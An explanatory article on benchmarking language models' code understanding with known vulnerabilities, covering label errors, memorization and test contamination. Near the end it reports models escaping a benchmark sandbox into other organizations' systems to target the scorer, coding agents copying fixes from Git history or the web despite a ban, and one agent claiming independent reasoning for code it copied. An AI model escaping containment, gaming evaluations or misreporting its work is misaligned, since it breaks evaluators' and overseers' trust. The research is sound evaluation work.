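# Measuring whether AI models understand code, using known security vulnerabilities

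## What known vulnerabilities can test

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to read or change data without permission, or to stop the program from working. When someone finds a vulnerability, the software's developers normally repair the code and announce the problem. In open-source projects, the flawed code, the repaired code and the announcement all remain public. Researchers use these records to test large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code. They give a model code from the record, ask whether it contains a flaw, and check the answer against the record. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) found 227 studies of this kind of detection from January 2020 to June 2025.

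A model that answers correctly about a known vulnerability may have worked out what the code does, or it may have seen the flaw during training or responded to some habit of style that flawed code shares. A correct answer is therefore not enough to show that the model understands the code.

### Records, categories and repairs

The CVE Program (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a voluntary international effort that gives each disclosed vulnerability a public identifier, or CVE, made of a year and a serial number. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorized organizations, many of them makers of the affected software, assign the identifiers. They must reject an identifier if nobody publicly discloses the vulnerability. More than 40,000 CVEs appeared in 2024, according to Kaniewski and colleagues.

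A CVE identifies one flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, sorts flaws into kinds. CWE-416, for example, is "Use After Free", in which a program frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it. The categories form a hierarchy, from broad families such as improper control of a resource's lifetime down to narrow variants.

Programmers record changes to their code as commits, each of which lists the lines removed and added and includes a message explaining the change. The commit that repairs a vulnerability is its fix commit, and the code just before and just after it forms a vulnerable–patched pair. The two versions usually differ very little. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects, and the median repair changed one file and seven lines. A pair therefore works somewhat like a controlled experiment, with the flaw present in one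 version and absent from the other, though some fix commits also contain unrelated edits that lead to wrong labels.

### One flaw in the Linux kernel

CVE-2024-41010 is a flaw in the network traffic code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Components that handle traffic attach to a small structure in memory called `tcx_entry`, and the kernel frees that memory once no component needs it. To track whether the entry was still needed, the kernel used a field in it, `miniq_active`, that could hold only true or false.

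That works as long as only one component uses the entry at a time. But when one component replaces another, both can depend on the same entry for a while. The new component sets the field to true, which it already was, and then the old one sets it to false. The kernel now has no record that the entry is still in use, so it frees the memory while the new component still holds a reference to it.

Daniel Borkmann, a kernel developer, repaired this in July 2024 by turning the field into a counter. The count stands at 2 during the overlap, drops to 1 when the old component leaves, and reaches 0 only when the last one has gone. The Linux kernel's *bpf* commit, filed under the name of the subsystem it changes, adds 15 lines and removes 10 across two files. These are the central ones (a minus sign marks a removed line, a plus sign an added one, and `u32` is a whole number):

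```
include/net/tcx.h
-   bool miniq_active;
+   u32 miniq_active;

net/sched/sch_ingress.c
-   tcx_miniq_set_active(entry, true);
+   tcx_miniq_inc(entry);
```

The CVE Program's *CVE-2024-41010* (2024) record lists both files, the affected kernel versions and links to the repair. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds the category, CWE-416, in *CVE-2024-41010 Detail*, published on 17 July 2024. A test-maker can take the question and the full answer from these pages, and so can anyone assembling training data.

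Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) use this flaw in *Calibration Without Comprehension* to show why tests need to include more than one function at a time. In `sch_ingress.c` alone, the removed line looks harmless because it just marks the entry as active when a component starts up. Only the declaration in `tcx.h` shows that the mark is a single true-or-false value, which can't keep track of two users.

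Noticing the type is still not enough. If Borkmann had changed `bool` to `u32` and nothing else, the flaw would have remained, because a number that two components each set to 1 is still 1. Understanding this code means knowing that the old function overwrites the value when it should count, that two components can overlap, that the first one to leave therefore triggers the release, and that the other then accesses freed memory. A reader who knows this can also explain why the counter fixes the flaw, and would reach the same conclusion if `miniq_active` had another name. Semantic understanding here means judging code by what it does when run, so that answers change when the flaw is removed and stay the same when only the wording changes.

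The need for outside context is common. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked 300 functions labelled vulnerable in three popular datasets and confirmed that 151 were. None of the 151 could be shown to be vulnerable from the function's own code alone. The main missing piece was a type declaration, as in the kernel example, in only three cases. Far more often it was another function's code or the values that callers pass in.

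### Three explanations of a correct answer

A model that answers "vulnerable" when given the old kernel code may have analyzed the code as just described. It may instead have memorized the answer, drawing on stored training content rather than the code it was given. Memorization requires contamination, which means that test code, fixes or answers were in the training data, however they got there. The model may also have relied on a surface cue, such as a name, a comment or the function's length, that correlates with the label but does not cause the flaw.

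All three produce the same answer, "vulnerable". An experimenter can tell them apart only by changing the code. They can substitute the patched version, apply a semantics-preserving rewrite that changes names or layout but not behavior, or use flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its developer says the main training data stop.

| Source of the answer | Code patched | Code reworded | Flaw newer than the training data |
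|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Answer changes to "safe" | Answer stays | Accuracy holds on flaws of equal difficulty |
| Memorization | Answer stays "vulnerable", unless the model also stored the repair | Accuracy falls as the text departs from the stored version | Accuracy falls |
| Surface cues | Answer usually stays, since most cues survive the repair | Accuracy falls if the rewrite removes the cue | Accuracy holds if new code has the same cues |

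Each column has a limitation. A fix commit shows the code before and after the fix, so a model could in principle have memorized both versions. A model can't have memorized new flaws, but it could still rely on surface cues, because next year's code in the same project will look much like this year's. Rewriting code makes both memorization and surface cues less useful, but convoluted rewrites may also make real analysis harder.

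*RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in the programming language Rust, shows directly what strong memorization looks like. It deliberately trained three open models on the test set. Their scores for locating the flawed lines rose by 47 to 72 points, then fell by 44 to 77 points on altered versions of the code. Four models without this extra training showed no comparable drop, which counts against heavy memorization in their case. A model that had seen a flaw only once or twice in a vast training set would presumably show weaker signs of memorization.

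Surface cues alone are enough to score close to the best published detector on two of three vulnerability datasets. Risse and colleagues trained a conventional statistical classifier, which cannot analyze code, only on how many times each word occurs in a function. On the BigVul dataset it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.86, against 0.96 for the best published detector. On Devign it scored 0.62 against 0.68, but on DiverseVul only 0.11 against 0.48. Risse and colleagues note that this does not prove that the published detectors used such cues.

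*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five language models fine-tuned on vulnerability data relied on surface patterns. The researchers expected such a model to do well when the safe examples were unrelated functions, but badly when they were patched versions of the vulnerable ones. They also expected it to do worse when the vulnerable and patched versions were more alike, and when the code was rewritten. Models trained to give only a verdict showed all of these signs, although their performance depended only slightly on similarity, with correlations below 0.1.

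Zibaeirad and Vieira tested eight models on Linux kernel code from before 2025 and from 2025 onward. Average accuracy was 44.3% on the older code and 44.7% on the newer code, with refusals counted as errors. Guessing would give 50%. The models showed no visible advantage from memorization, but their accuracy on the older code was already so low that it had little room to fall, so the similar scores aren't evidence of analysis either.

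### What models have to do

In most tests, the model must decide whether a piece of code is vulnerable. Of the studies that Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed, 156 used this task, 90 had the model identify which kind of weakness the code contained, and 27 had it check for one named kind, such as a use-after-free flaw. Some studies used more than one of these tasks, and some also required the model to locate the flaw. A newer and harder task is to reproduce the vulnerability by running the program.

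A yes-or-no test is the easiest kind to pass without understanding the code. Random guessing gets half of a balanced test right, and a correct "yes" may rest on the wrong cause. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in which a call to `strncpy`, a routine that copies text, reads past the end of a piece of memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged the function but blamed a neighboring call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice". A test that scored only the verdict would have marked this answer correct, though a developer who followed it would have repaired the wrong line. Across the ten models in the study, 30.3% of correct verdicts came with wrong reasoning. Those models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to Grok-4, have all been superseded, so the figure is dated. But *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which examined five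 frontier models, found reasoning errors at similar rates on CVEs from after the models' training, so contamination alone does not explain them.

It may be impossible to tell whether an isolated function is vulnerable by analysing its code alone. Risse and colleagues took 90 functions labelled secure and found that they could write surrounding code that would make 82 of them vulnerable. A model that is consistently right about such functions without seeing the surrounding code must be relying on something other than analysis. Asking about one named weakness narrows the search, but it also gives the model part of the diagnosis, and a model can still answer yes every time.

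A model can score well at naming the CWE family by guessing if one family is much more common than the others. In Zibaeirad and Vieira's post-2024 set, one broad family covers 60.2% of the vulnerabilities. StarCoder2, an open model for code, had the best score for naming the right family, 61.0%, barely more than it would have got by always answering with that family. It never put the exact CWE first. Naming the exact CWE is harder to fake, provided the test has many categories and no single one dominates.

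A test that asks a model to locate the flaw is harder to pass by luck, since a file may have hundreds of lines. The test still offers little protection against memorization, as *RustMizan* showed with deliberately contaminated models. A model will also get some answers right by always pointing at calls known to be risky, such as `sprintf`.

In a reproduction task, the model has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. Wang and colleagues give a model, working as an agent that can run commands, the unpatched code and a short description of the vulnerability. They then run its input on the unpatched and patched versions of the program, both compiled with sanitizers, which are built-in checks that halt a program when it misuses memory. The input counts only if it crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one, so the model cannot pass by just answering "yes" or by causing a crash that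 the patch doesn't fix. At the hardest setting the agent gets only the code, and at the easiest it also gets the patch, so the task becomes reading a repair. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) combines discovery, reproduction and patching in one test with 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

Even reproducing a vulnerability does not strictly require understanding the code. Wang and colleagues took their vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds flaws without such understanding, by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs. An agent that can make repeated attempts and see the results may owe some of its successes to trial and error. The task also covers only flaws that sanitizers can detect, mainly memory errors in C and C++.

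### Counting right and wrong answers

For yes-or-no verdicts there are four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is vulnerable code that the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is vulnerable code that it passes as safe. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is safe code that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is safe code that it passes. Four measures follow:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real.
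- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real vulnerabilities that the model finds. The statistical literature calls it recall.
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe code that the model flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), which is high only when both parts are.

Zibaeirad and Vieira measured the rates used here for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. The counts below apply those rates to 1,000 vulnerable–patched pairs from before 2025.

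| | Vulnerable code | Patched code |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "vulnerable" | 961 (TP) | 955 (FP) |
| Model answers "safe" | 39 (FN) | 45 (TN) |

The detection rate is 0.961, but the false-alarm rate is 0.955. Precision is 0.50 and F1 is 0.66, slightly below the F1 of 0.67 that a program would get by printing "vulnerable" every time. GPT-4.1-mini had the opposite bias in the same test. It found 5.7% of the vulnerable samples and correctly passed 93.6% of the patched ones. Both models had an accuracy of about 50%. This tendency to give the same answer regardless of the code is called directional bias, and it shows only when the results for vulnerable and patched code appear separately.

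Precision also depends on how much of the code is vulnerable. In a paired test, half the functions are vulnerable by design. If only one function in a hundred were vulnerable, the same DeepSeek-R1 rates would give a precision of about 1%, no better than picking functions at random. Some false alarms may also be miscounted, because patched code is free of one known flaw but may contain others. Wang and colleagues found 18 historical patches that had not fully repaired the problem they addressed, and a model that correctly flagged such code would be scored as wrong.

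## How the corpora are labelled, and where the labels fail

Public records describe flaws and repairs, but a test needs separate pieces of code, each labelled "vulnerable" or "safe". Experts need too long to label thousands of functions by hand, so the makers of most large corpora let a program do it. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

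1. Find fix commits, by following links from a vulnerability database or a bug tracker.
2. Extract every function that the commit changed.
3. Label the old version of each changed function "vulnerable".
4. Label the new versions "safe", along with functions that the commit left alone.

This is cheap and yields hundreds of thousands of samples, but every step can introduce errors.

### From a repair to a label

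Devign (2019), BigVul (2020) and DiverseVul (2023) are three well-known datasets of C and C++ functions. Devign's makers searched commit messages for security-related words and had people check the matches. BigVul's makers followed links from CVE records to the fixes, then labelled the functions changed by each fix as vulnerable and all other functions in the same files as safe. DiverseVul's makers also labelled changed functions as vulnerable. Errors in these datasets affect much of the literature. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers from leading venues between 2020 and 2024 and found that 36 used BigVul and 36 used Devign.

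The first step fails when the commit is not a security repair. Ding and colleagues examined 50 functions that Devign labels vulnerable and found that 58% had nothing to do with security, mostly because the whole commit was unrelated to it. One commit had the message "instrument memory management", which sounds like a security repair but isn't. Following links from CVE records is usually more reliable, but Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, found that BigVul traces most reports about the Chromium browser to the wrong code. Chromium supplies 36% of the dataset's vulnerable entries.

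Even with the right commit, the third step can go wrong, because programmers often change more than the flawed function. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Zstandard, a data-compression library. The fix commit for CVE-2019-11922 changes four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. One of them, `ZSTD_buildCTable`, could write to memory without first checking that there was room, and the commit adds the check. The commit only adds debugging messages to the other three, so their labels are wrong.

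The repair itself requires some of the extra edits. If a programmer fixes a function by giving it a new parameter, every function that calls it has to change too. Risse and colleagues attributed 48% of the wrong labels they found in BigVul, and 66% of those in DiverseVul, to changes of this kind. Unrelated edits, such as new comments or spacing, accounted for another 31% in each dataset.

Several teams have checked how many of the "vulnerable" labels are correct:

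| Dataset | Croft and colleagues, 70 functions each | Risse and colleagues, 100 each | Ding and colleagues, 50 each | Zhang and Chen, all functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | 47% | 24% | not tested |
| BigVul | 54% | 39% | 25% | 40% |
| DiverseVul | not tested | 65% | 60% | 56% |

Ding and colleagues took their BigVul and DiverseVul figures from an earlier audit by DiverseVul's makers. The figures for Devign differ so much mainly because the teams defined a vulnerable function differently. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed code was relevant to the reported flaw, so a function that only calls the flawed one could count. Ding and colleagues accepted a label only if the function was a security risk by itself. Human judgment also varies. Croft's and Risse's teams checked the same 70 functions from BigVul and agreed on 77% of them.

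Zhang and Chen tried to check the labels by running the code. They had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, rebuild the old software, try to trigger a fault in each labelled function, and then do the same on the repaired version. The agent could reject a label only if it had run the disputed code and could explain from the source why the function was not at fault. It rejected 43% of BigVul's labels and 11% of DiverseVul's. It left another 32% of DiverseVul's undecided, so the 56% in the table is probably too low. Two of the authors reviewed 581 decisions without seeing the agent's answers, and agreed with at least 90% in every group. But a confirmed label shows only that the function has some defect, which may not be the one in the CVE record.

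### Safe code, duplicates and categories

The "safe" labels rest on weaker evidence than the "vulnerable" ones, since they usually mean only that nobody has reported a flaw in that function. Zhang and Chen compared BigVul, DiverseVul and a newer dataset, PrimeVul, ignoring comments and spacing. They found that 2,707 of the 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appeared with a "safe" label.

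Copies cause a different problem when researchers fine-tune a model on one part of a dataset and test it on another, because the model can answer a test question by matching it to a training example. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set had exact copies in its training set. For CVEfixes, a similar dataset, the figure was 18.9%. Random splits also mix older and newer code, so a model may train on a function's repair and then be tested on the earlier, flawed version. When Croft and colleagues removed near-copies, a detector's overall score fell by 14% on Devign but did not change on BigVul.

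Labels for the exact CWE are less reliable than yes-or-no labels because they can be wrong, missing or ambiguous. The record for the Zstandard flaw gives CWE-362, a race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. But Zhang and Chen found a missing size check, so a model that correctly described the flaw would fail a test of the exact category. Among the 15,890 vulnerable functions in their corrected collection, 1,709 have no category and 2,151 have more than one. Categories also overlap. For example, CWE-787 (writing outside the bounds of a piece of memory) falls under the broader CWE-119.

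### What a wrong label does to a score

Suppose that only 39 of 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" in BigVul were vulnerable, as in Risse and colleagues' sample. A model that judged all 100 correctly would flag only those 39, so its measured detection rate would be 39%. A model that had learned to flag any function that security patches tend to change could score 100%, as could one that had memorized the dataset's labels.

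Sometimes the flaw is not in the sample. One BigVul entry contains 23 lines of a 129-line function, and Zhang and Chen found that the faulty memory access was in the missing part. A model that correctly classified those 23 lines as safe would be scored as missing a vulnerability.

Zhang and Chen also measured how much detectors gain from wrong labels. They scored the same predictions from LineVul, a detector fine-tuned on BigVul, against the original and the corrected labels, leaving out functions whose labels they could not settle. With the corrected labels, LineVul's precision fell from 0.91 to 0.47, while its detection rate stayed at about 0.8. Nearly half of its alarms had counted as correct only because the original labels were wrong. LineVul had learned to reproduce these errors from its training data. A general-purpose model without that training would not have this advantage, and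 could look worse than LineVul on the original labels even if it analyzed the code better.

### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to reduce these errors without labelling everything by hand. They merged BigVul, DiverseVul, CVEfixes and a fourth dataset, CrossVul, and left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security. They then removed functions that were identical apart from spacing, and labelled a function vulnerable only if it met one of two conditions:

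- It was the only function that the security commit changed.
- The NVD's description of the flaw named the function, or named its file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

The team dropped any commit in which no function met either condition. This left 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects. The team then checked 50 functions for each condition and found that 86% of the labels were correct for the first and 92% for the second. These are small samples, but Zhang and Chen's agent later confirmed 92% of the 6,004 PrimeVul labels it tested.

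Ding and colleagues also changed how they divided the data. They used the oldest 80% of functions by commit date for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, and kept functions from the same commit in the same set. For a stricter test, they collected 5,480 pairs of vulnerable functions and their patched versions that share at least 80% of their text.

They then fine-tuned five open models for code and measured F1, shown here as a percentage:

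| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.9 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| CodeBERT | 62.9 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| UniXcoder | 65.5 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| StarCoder2 | 68.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 19.6 |

The paper's headline result is StarCoder2's drop from 68.3 to 3.1, but the model that scored 3.1 was trained on one dataset and tested on another. When trained on PrimeVul, it scored 18.1, which is the fairer comparison and still a drop of about 50 points.

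Part of that loss comes from the mix of samples. Vulnerable functions make up about 6% of BigVul but under 3% of PrimeVul's test set, and F1 falls as they become rarer, even if the detector is just as good. A detector that found 60% of flaws and raised false alarms on 2% of safe code would have an F1 of about 62 with BigVul's mix and 52 with PrimeVul's. Most of the fall must therefore have other causes. Wrong labels can account for much of it, since Zhang and Chen's label corrections alone lowered the F1 of five detectors on BigVul by between 4 and 27 points. Ding and colleagues changed the labels, the duplicates and the split together, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

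Those models are small and old by 2026 standards, but PrimeVul is still in use. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses it as the common test for comparing detection systems. In *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested recent models on PrimeVul's pairs, with no project in both the training and test sets. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged both versions correctly in 27.3% of pairs, while random guessing would get about 25%. A small model they trained to look up related code reached 37.8%.

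The rules that improve PrimeVul's labels also exclude any repair that changes several functions, unless the NVD description points to one of them. The dataset therefore probably underrepresents flaws that involve several parts of a program, and these may be the ones that require the most understanding.

### Functions without their callers

A correct label doesn't help if the sample leaves out code needed to tell whether the function is vulnerable. This was true of all 151 functions that Risse and colleagues confirmed as vulnerable. One of their examples, CVE-2021-29599, involves a function that divides by a number called `num_splits`, which crashes the program if that number is zero. Whether it can be zero depends on the functions that call this one. If they all check it first, there is no vulnerability, even though the code inside the function is the same.

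Li and colleagues got a lower figure. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the code of 138 vulnerable functions, with a summary of each known flaw, and asked whether the function alone was enough for a correct verdict. The model classified 99 of them (72%) as needing outside evidence. The summaries may have made some functions look easier to judge than they would be for a model searching for an unknown flaw. Li and colleagues also relied on one model's classifications, whereas two people independently checked each function in the earlier study. Still, both studies found that most functions lack information needed for a correct verdict.

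PrimeVul has this problem too, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that judging a single function "may be asking an impossible question". A careful model would answer that it depends on the function's callers, but a yes-or-no test doesn't allow that answer. Risse and colleagues suggest letting models decline to answer, or asking them for the conditions under which the function would be vulnerable. A test can then check whether those conditions occur in the real program.

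PrimeVul records the commits so that researchers can retrieve the surrounding code, but *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) found that simply adding this code did not effectively solve the problem. Adding code may also leave the surface cues in place, so a high score on whole files would still need checking.

### Flaws that nobody found

These corpora contain only flaws that somebody has found, disclosed and fixed in public code. Each of these conditions affects which flaws the test contains.

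People and tools search some software much harder than the rest. In Zhang and Chen's corrected collection, Linux and Chrome supply 37% of all functions, and the ten largest project groups supply half. Disclosure also depends on the vendor. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in cryptographic software, notes that some vendors don't register CVEs and others tend to report only severe flaws. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that developers make the easy fixes first, so the flaws that remain open are not a random sample. Fixes that need a redesign will therefore tend to reach a corpus late or not at all.

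Nobody knows how many flaws are missing. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, used the theory of computing to examine the claim that the number is manageably small, and found little support for it. Code that developers later repaired provides some direct evidence, because its history shows which flaws were already present at an earlier date. Croft and colleagues cite their own previous study of one dataset, which found at least twice as many of these hidden flaws as known ones. That count includes only flaws that were eventually discovered.

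A detection rate measured on such a corpus is the share of already discovered flaws that a model finds. If people and tools consistently overlook some kinds of flaw, the corpus will contain few examples of them, and missing them will barely lower a model's score.

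## How known vulnerabilities reach models and test environments

A dataset with correct labels and enough surrounding code can still measure memory if the model was trained on the answers. Training data may include the original public vulnerability records or the datasets that researchers make from them. An agent that can run commands may also find the answer on the test machine.

### Routes to an answer

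| What reaches the model | What the model could then do without analyzing the code |
|---|---|
| The vulnerable code | Recognize the project and file, though nothing in the code marks the flaw |
| The fix commit | Reproduce the repair, or notice that the code it is given lacks it |
| The advisory or commentary on it | Name the flaw and its category once it recognizes the function |
| The benchmark file with its labels | Give the dataset's answer, even where that answer is wrong |
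| Fine-tuning data that overlaps the test | Match a test function to a labelled training example |
| Answers left within reach during the test | Look up the answer or copy it |

The first three routes are hard to close because training sets for code models contain much more than finished programs. The Stack v2, an open collection made for training such models, holds over 3 billion files in more than 600 programming and markup languages (*Cracks in The Stack*, 2025). It also includes GitHub issues and pull requests (*How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, 2025), where developers report problems and discuss changes before accepting them. A model trained on this collection could have been exposed to a fix together with an explanation of what was wrong.

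Seeing an explanation of a vulnerability matters more than seeing the vulnerable code. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) distinguishes leaks of a test's text from leaks of the text together with its labels. For CVE-2024-41010, a reader would learn about the flaw from the commit message but not from the old kernel code.

Keeping the test file private closes only the fourth route. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that a hidden test is contaminated from the start if its makers wrote it from public documents that are also in the training data. It names cybersecurity as a field where such contamination is endemic, because somebody has to document the right answers publicly before a test can use them.

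Copies of the test items themselves may be fairly rare in training data. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) searched a model's training data for near-copies of items from 83 software engineering benchmarks. On average, it found near-copies of 4.8% of the items in Python benchmarks, 2.8% in Java benchmarks and 0.7% in benchmarks for C and C++, the languages of most vulnerability datasets. But the search matched similar text, so it would not have counted an advisory that describes a test item's flaw in ordinary English.

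The last route is through the test environment and doesn't depend on training. A copy of a software project often comes with its Git history, the record of its commits, which may include the fix. Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) built *VEX-BENCH* to test whether a known flaw in a software library affects programs that use it. They deleted the Git history and kept the labels outside the isolated environment where each agent worked. Angulo and colleagues argue that testers must check for this kind of leak in every run, because a benchmark's makers can't know what a later tester's agent will be able to reach.

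Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and into other organizations' systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first said the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that they had targeted the scoring program.

### Leakage in published research

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two reviewers reading each paper. They concluded that data leakage affected, or probably affected, 47 of the papers (65%), though another passage gives the figure as 57%.

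The reviewers rated leakage as only "likely" in 27 of the 47 papers. They used this rating, for example, when the test data had been online before the model's training cutoff. They found leakage throughout 15 papers and in parts of another five. Only ten of the 47 discussed leakage.

Evertz and colleagues also measured the effect of leaked test data by leaking it deliberately. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small open model for code, on 60% of the functions in Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, and tested it on 20%. Then they trained five more models for each dataset, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the test functions to the training data. F1 rose almost linearly with the share of the test set leaked, and at 20% it was already 0.08 to 0.11 higher than with no leak. One would expect a linear rise if each leaked function helped the model with that function and little else.

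These models were trained on the exact test functions with their labels, in ten passes over the training data. This resembles the overlap between BigVul's training and test sets. A general-purpose model trained on a fix commit once or twice among billions of files had much weaker exposure, and the experiment does not show how much this weaker exposure would raise its score.

*BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) also found that overlap between training and test data raised scores on classifying vulnerabilities. The gain disappeared on records that did not overlap. This suggests the gain came from leakage, because a model that had become better at the task should have improved on those records too.

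### Looking for PrimeVul in models' memory

Evertz and colleagues next looked for signs that existing models had memorized PrimeVul. For each of 100 commits in the dataset, they gave seven models the project's name, the commit's identifier and the first half of its message, and asked for the full message. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. None reconstructed a single message, even when the team accepted answers that shared 75% of their words with the original. The models also failed to complete any of 100 functions when given the first half of each.

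A model's safety training might stop it from repeating text it has stored. To check this, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 complete commit messages and tried again, but the model still reproduced none of the originals. They did not do this with the other models.

Finally, they searched Common Crawl, a public web archive widely used for training, for addresses connected with PrimeVul's projects. They found none and concluded that leakage was unlikely in this case.

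The Common Crawl search adds little to that conclusion because it covered only the snapshots listed in the GPT-3 paper from 2020, while the tested models date from 2024 and 2025. Developers can also get code without crawling the web. The Stack v2, for instance, draws on Software Heritage, a large archive of source code.

The attempts to extract text are better evidence, but 100 samples can only rule out frequent memorization. A model that could complete 1% of PrimeVul's commit messages would have about a 37% chance of completing none of the 100, and zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The test also requires nearly exact wording, so it could miss a model that can't recite a commit message but associates a function's name with a past vulnerability, which would be enough for a yes-or-no answer.

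More recent models gave a similar result on a smaller sample. For VEX-BENCH, Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the text of 19 pull requests from before the models' cutoffs. In 38 attempts they got one match, ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), because the text repeated a title already in the prompt. GPT-5.5 refused or returned nothing six times. The team also read the pull requests behind all 75 of their cases and found that none contained the answer their experts had assigned, so even a model that had memorized every pull request would have had to work out the answer. Few vulnerability datasets have this protection, because most take their labels straight from the fix.

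### Coding agents that reproduced old fixes

Much stronger signs of memory come from a test in which models write code. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks based on commits that fixed vulnerabilities in Python projects. For each task, they took the project as it stood just before the fix and deleted the feature that contained the flaw. They then had a model write a request for that feature without mentioning security. The agent under test has to write the feature again from this request.

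FuncPass is the share of tasks in which the new code passes the functional tests, and SecPass is the share in which it also passes the security tests. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the agent had to write a password check. Claude 4 Sonnet's version accepted and rejected the right passwords, but its response times could reveal which usernames existed. In its best setup, the model scored 57% on FuncPass but only 11.8% on SecPass.

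Zhao and colleagues deleted the feature from the flawed version of the project so that nothing from the fix would leak into the task. But they took the fixes from the previous ten years of public commits, any of which could be in a model's training data.

Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, runs a public leaderboard based on SusVibes. In June 2026 it examined some unexpectedly high scores. Compagna (2026) reports in *Recall, not reasoning* that the company confirmed 182 cases of what it calls cheating across the leaderboard. It attributed 137 to memory of training data. Six involved corrected code left in the agent's workspace, and in most of the rest the agent looked up the fix in the Git history or on the web.

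The evidence that the agent was relying on memory was that its solutions contained text it had no visible way of knowing. Some reproduced comments hundreds of characters long from the original fix, occasionally with the same typos. Others included the flaw's CVE number, which was not in the prompt. In a task from Plone, a system for managing websites, the agent's code included the original developers' comment "You can control which mimetypes may be shown inline" and their lists of permitted and forbidden file types, none of which was in the task description.

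In one case involving Mako, a Python library for generating web pages, the workspace contained a second, already repaired copy of the library that the project's testing tools had installed. Claude Opus 4.8 found this copy and printed the function it had been asked to write. It immediately wrote that the copy confirmed an implementation it had "reasoned out independently", although the log contained no earlier draft. It then copied the function character for character, including a comment that referred to a numbered bug report. An auditor who saw only the finished code could easily have concluded that the model had reproduced it from memory, because only the log of the agent's commands showed where it came from.

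Endor Labs then revised its scores. These are the results for the four newest combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it, in percent:

| Agent software and model | FuncPass before | FuncPass after | SecPass before | SecPass after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 73.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.9 | 75.4 | 24.7 | 20.7 |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 16.3 | 14.0 |
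| Cursor, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.5 | 79.3 | 16.9 | 17.9 |

Some of these changes came from a correction to how the company scored the security tests. The old method counted failures without checking which tests had failed, so one solution for Pillow, an image library, passed even though it failed the only test that mattered. Compagna says that cheating was the larger cause, but does not separate the two effects. A model that lost credit for a memorized solution might still have solved the problem without it.

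Endor Labs sells products for finding flaws in code, so it benefits if people distrust code written by AI. Compagna gives no error rate for classifying the 137 cases. Calling these cases cheating is also debatable. The prompt banned "any other method of recovering an existing fix", but a model may be unable to distinguish a line it remembers from one it has worked out. Compagna accepts that using remembered knowledge is not necessarily wrong in ordinary programming.

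Similar text doesn't prove memory either. Two programmers who add the same missing check to the same function may well write the same line. Long identical comments are much harder to explain as coincidence, so the clearest of Endor's cases are convincing. *PatchBench* (2026) also found models producing patches very similar to historical ones, but it does not claim to have identified memorized training data, because the models' developers keep that data secret. OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion about SWE-bench Verified, its own test of general bug fixing. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI withdrew the test after finding that leading models reproduced the reference patches almost word for word.

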